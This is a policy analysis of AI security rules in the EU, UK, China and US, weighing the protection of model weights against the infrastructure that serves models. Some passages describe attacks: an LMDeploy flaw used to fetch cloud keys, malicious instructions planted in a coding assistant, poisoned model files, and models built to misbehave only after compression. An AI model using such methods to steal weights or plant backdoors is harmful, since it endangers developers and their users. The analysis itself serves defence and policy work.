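Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was among the original signatories. Those that publish their weights would have little to do under the security commitment anyway.

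The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office's powers to enforce them were due to start in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. The office should now be able to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The extra year for existing models is of little use to leading developers, because most of their current models came out after August 2025. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. It is too early to tell how strictly the office will interpret "adequate".

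### Guidance and research in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom appears to have no law specifically about model weights, though its general laws against hacking cover outsiders who break in to steal them. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, whose 13 principles cover ordinary business systems as well as frontier models. Under the code, developers should keep track of their models and protect them, publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they share, and limit how fast outside users can query their models, which makes distillation and model extraction harder. ETSI, a European standards body, has since based a technical standard on the code, so it may influence companies outside Britain.

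Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart had published earlier guidelines in November 2023, which treated stealing a model's weights and copying the model through its answers as two ways to cause the same loss. None of this guidance sets a level of security for the most capable models. Britain has arguably contributed more through research by its AI Security Institute, which helped show how few documents can poison a model and took part in the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

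### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban 14 and restrict 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

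The draft distinguishes between moving a model and using it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. A Chinese company would probably need a licence to run such a model in a data centre in Singapore, since it would have to put the weights there. It could serve the same customers from a data centre in China without one. The US Commerce Department's older advice on cloud software made a similar distinction, but its short-lived directive to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted access itself.

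The draft would exempt technology that is already public, so it would not affect existing downloads of Kimi K3. New open-source exports of restricted technology would still need a license, though the process would be simpler. That might give the government influence over which future models Chinese companies can publish, and therefore over the supply of free substitutes for stolen American weights.

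The catalogue is still a draft, but some transfers have required advance registration since the day it was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Like American export controls, the rules would do little to stop a foreign spy.

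## Does Washington neglect the infrastructure that runs deployed models?

Federal agencies have published a good deal of advice on protecting the computers that run finished AI models, but no federal rule written for AI requires private companies to follow it. The rules that did bind companies, or were meant to, mainly concerned model weights, and the government enforces none of them today. The charge of neglect is therefore partly right about the lack of requirements, but mostly wrong if it means that Washington has ignored the subject.

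### A flaw in serving software

LMDeploy is a free program for serving models that read both text and images. A customer can send it the web address of a picture, and the server fetches the picture for the model. Versions before 0.12.3 did not check where the address led, so an outsider could make the server fetch information from its owner's private network.

Reports in April 2026 said that attackers had exploited this flaw within 13 hours of its disclosure. Sysdig, the security company that saw the attack, gives the interval as 12 hours and 31 minutes in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). That is consistent with GitHub's public notice of the flaw, *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), which appeared at 15:04 UTC on 21 April, and an attack at 03:35 UTC the next morning.

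LMDeploy's developers had posted their own notice on 18 April, in a place few people monitor, so the attacker may have had three and a half days to act on it. The target was a honeypot, a decoy Sysdig had set up to attract intruders. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, names no real victim.

The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. One tried to get the keys the server uses to identify itself to its cloud provider. Others looked for databases on the same machine, and one tried a command that can disconnect the servers in a cluster from each other, which could have caused an outage. The flaw, which was in how the server loads pictures, did not let the attacker run programs on the server. But Sysdig points out that such machines often have broad permissions in their owner's cloud account, including access to stored model files, so the flaw could still have given the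 attacker access to the weights.

Few companies update their software fast enough to beat such an attacker. If a company installs updates every 30 days and a notice appears at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the next update comes within 12.5 hours is 12.5 / 720, or about 1.7%. With daily updates, the chance is about 52%.

An update may not end the problem either. *CVE-2026-63764*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a later flaw in LMDeploy. The updated program checked the address a customer gave, but not any address that page redirected the server to.

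More widely used software has had worse flaws. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Endangered AI* (2026), Heiding and Inglis describe a flaw that the security company Wiz found in NVIDIA's serving software in 2025. An attacker could have used it to steal weights, change a model's answers and leak customers' data. There is no evidence that anyone did so before Wiz found it.

### Stolen accounts, exposed data and false answers

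Criminals can profit from a model without breaking into the servers that run it. In 2024 Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run expensive models on victims' accounts, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The thieves wanted computing time, which they could resell, and had no use for the weights.

Users' data is another target. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so better protection of weights would not have kept that data safe.

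An attacker may also want a model to give bad answers. Someone who wants a bank's fraud detector to fail, for example, doesn't need a copy of it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), by two researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, argues that attackers are turning from familiar goals, such as spreading through a network, to influencing what AI systems produce. Its examples are slowing a system down, making it less accurate and flooding its users with false alarms.

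The software around a model offers several ways to do this:

- In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. They failed to run only because of a syntax error, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from an advocacy group.
- In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face whose files contained malicious code. Smith and Ingram note that such files were still appearing a year later.
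- Developers often compress a model before deploying it. Researchers have built models that behave normally until someone compresses them, so a test of the original would miss the problem.

### Outages and physical attacks

A model can also stop working. An attacker can flood a service with requests that take a lot of computation to answer but cost much less to send. Equipment also fails without any attack. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a federal draft on protecting AI data centres, reports that hardware in the largest ones fails daily and sometimes hourly.

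In March 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East with drones and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. The strikes show that states will attack cloud computing in a war, but not that they specifically want to stop AI models, because Amazon's data centres serve all kinds of customers.

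An attacker can take a data centre offline by damaging the power or network infrastructure outside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation identifies large power transformers as a weak point, because they often stand in lightly guarded substations and losing one could put a data centre out of action for months. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Many also send their traffic through the same few internet exchanges, and a data centre without working cables cannot serve users even if it has power.

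### What federal agencies advise

In April 2024, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published advice on deploying AI systems securely, which is the guidance closest to this subject. It tells organisations to harden the computers that run a model, secure its interfaces, monitor its behaviour and install updates promptly. It also tells them to isolate the weights and restrict the interfaces that give access to them. The advice is mainly for organisations that run models someone else developed, such as a hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model, and was not written for a frontier developer serving millions of customers.

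NSA, CISA and their partners followed it in May 2025 with advice on the data that AI systems learn from and use, including the risks of poisoned data and untrustworthy suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security had published a broader, voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, the operators of services such as power and water, governments and civil society. Cloud providers, for example, should vet their suppliers and protect their buildings.

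NIST's overlays, which adapt its security controls to AI, are more technical. NIST plans them for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. Four of the five are about using AI, so the project gives at least as much attention to deployment as to developers' secrets. In its concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST names "model integrity, training data security, and potential misuse" as the areas where AI differs most from other software. In December NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing AI-related security risks.

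Some federal guidance on AI security is meant to protect other systems from AI, and offers little to the companies that run the models. For example, CISA and its foreign partners have issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control machinery in places like power stations. *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* (Robb, 2026) describes this guidance as concerned with the risk that AI poses to those systems.

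### A draft for AI data centres

The most substantial federal document on the subject is the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST and its AI testing centre, CAISI, published on 27 July 2026. It responds to the AI Action Plan's call for technical standards for high-security data centres and covers both training and inference.

The draft divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storing data, giving users access and managing the whole system. In the access zone, a gateway receives every request and passes it to a suitable server. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes NIST's description of the gateway as "a critical security chokepoint". A company can use the gateway to filter requests, limit their number and keep records, but an intruder who controls it may be able to read or change everything that passes through.

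The draft covers many threats besides theft, including poisoned data, distillation, insiders, floods of costly requests, and customers who break out of their share of a machine into someone else's. Its remedies include confidential computing, constant checks on users and devices, and a human decision before a new model goes into service. It also mentions that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves, which is the idea behind upload limits.

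Several things limit what the draft can achieve:

- **It is voluntary for companies.** Wiley notes that earlier NIST publications later became conditions of federal contracts, so this one may too.
- **It leaves out the building.** Guards, fences, power, cooling, suppliers and staff are the subject of a separate effort. Drone strikes and failed transformers therefore fall outside the draft.
- **It may not reach the data centres that prompted it.** The Action Plan asked for standards because the military and intelligence agencies need protection from the most capable states. By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve.

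The draft also offers only "basic" recommendations and is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST stopped taking comments on it on 25 September.

Experts outside government have also found inference hard to standardise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares existing standards with the needs of single-owner data centres that only train models. It excludes inference because adding functions makes the problem much more complex.

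### Counting the federal instruments

The table below lists the main federal documents since July 2023 that promise, order or recommend protection for AI systems. It leaves out bills, general cybersecurity rules, and measures about who may use a model or how models should behave, such as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic and the September accord.

A document's main object is what its most specific measures protect. The next column lists anything else that at least one of its measures addresses. "Infrastructure" means the infrastructure that runs deployed models, and "outputs" includes both false answers and answers that distillers copy.

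| Instrument | Main object | Also covers | Against whom | Does it bind? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Weights | – | Insiders and hackers | No | Promises that nobody could verify |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Weights | Training process | Sophisticated attackers | Large developers, until January 2025 | Reporting duty has ended |
| NSA and CISA deployment guidance, April 2024 | Infrastructure | Weights, outputs | Hackers | No | Published advice |
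| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Weights | Infrastructure | Foreign spies | Agencies | Tasks for agencies |
| Homeland Security framework, November 2024 | Infrastructure | Weights, outputs | Attackers and accidents | No | Published advice |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weights | Infrastructure | Foreign states and insiders | Exporters, but Commerce does not enforce it | No effect in practice |
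| NSA and CISA data guidance, May 2025 | Outputs | – | People who poison data | No | Published advice |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Infrastructure | Weights, outputs, government systems | Hackers, insiders and states | No | NIST's data-centre draft; slow progress elsewhere |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile, from August 2025 | Infrastructure | Weights, outputs | Attackers in general | No | Drafts |
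| Defence act, section 1512 | Government systems | Weights, outputs | Hackers and compromised suppliers | Defense Department | Unclear |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Weights | Infrastructure, outputs | Insiders and outsiders | Contractors, once the department writes the rules | Rules still to come |
| Defence act, section 6601 | Weights | Outputs | Hostile states | The NSA, which must write guidance | Unclear |
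| Distillation memorandum, April 2026 | Outputs | – | Foreign distillers | No | Warnings to other governments |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Government systems | Models shared for testing | Hackers who use AI | Agencies | Unpublished testing framework |
| National security memorandum, June 2026 | Weights and infrastructure | – | Foreign adversaries | Agencies | Tasks for agencies |
| NIST data-centre draft, July 2026 | Infrastructure | Weights, outputs | Thieves, other customers, distillers | No | Draft |
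| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Outputs | – | Six Chinese companies | No | Published advice |

Six documents focus mainly on weights, five on infrastructure, and one on both equally. This small difference means little because it depends on how the documents are grouped. NIST's overlays and Profile share a row, and listing them separately would make the count six each. Classifying the Action Plan under government systems would instead make it six to four.

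The column on binding force shows a clearer difference. Three of the six documents on weights placed duties on companies or are meant to do so, while none of the five on infrastructure does. But Trump revoked the first of those duties, Commerce does not enforce the second, and the third awaits the Defense Department's rules. Most of the technical advice that companies can read and use comes from the documents on infrastructure.

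All five documents that focus on infrastructure also deal with protecting models from theft, but only three of the six that focus on weights include measures for infrastructure. This modestly supports the claim that Washington neglects infrastructure.

Counting documents has serious weaknesses. It gives a page of advice the same weight as an act of Congress and leaves out classified work. The table also doesn't cover money or staff. Leaving out general rules probably makes infrastructure look less protected than it is. Cloud services that federal agencies use must meet federal security standards, and CISA keeps a catalogue of exploited software flaws that civilian agencies must fix by set dates. The LMDeploy flaw was not in the catalogue when Sysdig wrote. Wiley also mentions federal bans on some foreign-made equipment used in data centres.

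The clearest gap is in physical protection. None of the 17 documents is mainly about keeping models running through a power failure or an armed attack, and the data-centre draft postpones the subject. Outside these documents, the FBI has been contacting data-centre owners more often about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026). But experts at a House hearing in April said the government should do more to recognise what an attack could do.

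### The case for a critical infrastructure sector

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems "so vital" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, communications and information technology, and assigns each a lead agency. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the president to add AI. The proposed sector would include developers and their weights, data centres, chipmakers and the services through which people use models.

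The new sector would get a lead agency, a place in the national plan for managing risks, and intelligence assessments that officials could share with companies. The government would identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. A 2022 law would also require companies to report serious cyber incidents. The group wants Congress to go further, with audits of data centres and enforceable standards.

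CISA has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector: it is a coherent group of systems, disrupting it would do grave harm, existing arrangements leave a gap, and government coordination would help. The third test is the hardest for AI to meet. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy as sectors. Officials thought space systems were already part of many sectors, and they did not consider the bioeconomy's risks unique.

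Someone could object to a separate AI sector on the same grounds as a separate space sector. In testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, treated data centres as parts of the communications and information technology sectors and recommended ways for CISA to support them better. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that AI faces unparalleled dangers, such as stolen weights, poisoned training data, distillation, and the dependence of many services on a few models. This answer is reasonable for models but weak for buildings, because a drone or a failed electrical transformer threatens an ordinary data centre as much as an AI one. The best argument for a separate sector therefore depends largely on threats to the models.

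Other reports argue for protecting the data centres themselves. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres should keep working through attacks and accidents, and criticises the lack of a separate designation for the data-centre industry. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that policymakers mostly treated AI data centres like any others and made no separate effort to protect them. NIST's draft has since partly addressed that criticism.

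Heiding and Inglis want Congress to designate the sector, and expect this to let CISA set and enforce minimum security requirements. That probably overstates the effect of designation, because lead agencies mostly coordinate and advise. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to grant separate powers to set standards. Heiding and Inglis also concede that designation is not enough, and propose binding controls for frontier developers that would cover weight storage, training systems and insiders' access. These controls would not keep a service running or protect users' conversations, although the essay is about AI infrastructure as a whole.

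### Could CISA do the job?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead the new sector. The agency lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). It is now rehiring, and in September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. AI does not appear to be a priority for the agency. Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). CISA is also missing from the White House's AI task force. Experts thought its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

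Putting a different agency in charge might not be easier. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. Designation could also take time to bring benefits. The 2022 law on incident reports cannot take effect without a detailed regulation, which CISA was still finishing in September, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

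Some opponents worry about what information companies and the government would share. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes a lobbying campaign by AI industry groups to exchange more information about American citizens with federal law enforcement, at a time of growing public distrust of AI companies and data centres. According to Boguslaw, the industry wants designation as a way to get more money and surveillance. The concern is serious because the phrase "a threat to a data centre" can be applied to a peaceful protester as well as a saboteur. Congress could ease much of this concern by limiting the exchange to technical evidence of attacks, such as the addresses that hackers use, and to credible threats of violence.

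### Should weights come first?

The main argument for giving weights priority is that a theft cannot be undone. A company can restart a server, close a stolen account or repair a building, but it cannot recall a copied file. Heiding and Inglis call weights "a particular concern". The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also leaned toward protecting weights. Their top ten priorities include a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, ranked eighth, but nothing specifically about keeping services available.

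Duration is only part of the comparison. A rough measure of the expected harm per year is

expected harm = *f* × *D* × *h*

where *f* is the number of incidents a year, *D* is how many days each one lasts and *h* is the harm per day. Suppose a theft happens once in ten years and the copy stays useful for 300 days. That makes 0.1 × 300 = 30 days of harm a year on average. If there are five outages a year of two days each, they make ten. An outage would then have to do three times as much harm per day to matter equally. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities, and the answer depends on who uses the model. An outage that stops people from drafting emails is a nuisance, while one that disables a hospital's systems could kill patients.

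Some damage from attacks on deployed systems is also permanent. A company cannot make leaked conversations private again, just as it cannot recall stolen weights. False answers may also have led to irreversible decisions by the time anyone notices the answers were false.

Others reply that securing weights and securing the infrastructure that runs models partly overlap, because inference servers hold the weights. The deployment page of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for example, lists six security measures, such as encryption and restricted access, and all six protect weights.

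Protecting weights from theft sometimes conflicts with keeping a service running. A company that wants its service to survive the loss of a data centre will run the model in several places, which gives thieves more copies to attack. An upload limit can also make an outage easier to cause, because an attacker can request enough long answers to use up the allowance that all customers share.

Ordinary security measures on the servers are the easiest to justify, because they protect both the service and the weights. Sysdig recommends a setting that stops an attacker from using a flaw like LMDeploy's to get a server's cloud keys, which might give access to both. It also recommends letting inference servers contact only the storage that holds their models and the systems that keep their logs. That would have blocked only one of the LMDeploy attacker's ten requests, but it would make it harder for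 an intruder to send weights to an outside address. Backup power and spare electrical transformers don't protect weights, so the case for them depends on the value of the service itself. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of that protection, but those reasons are weaker for rare events such as a war, in which the government has more to lose than any single company.
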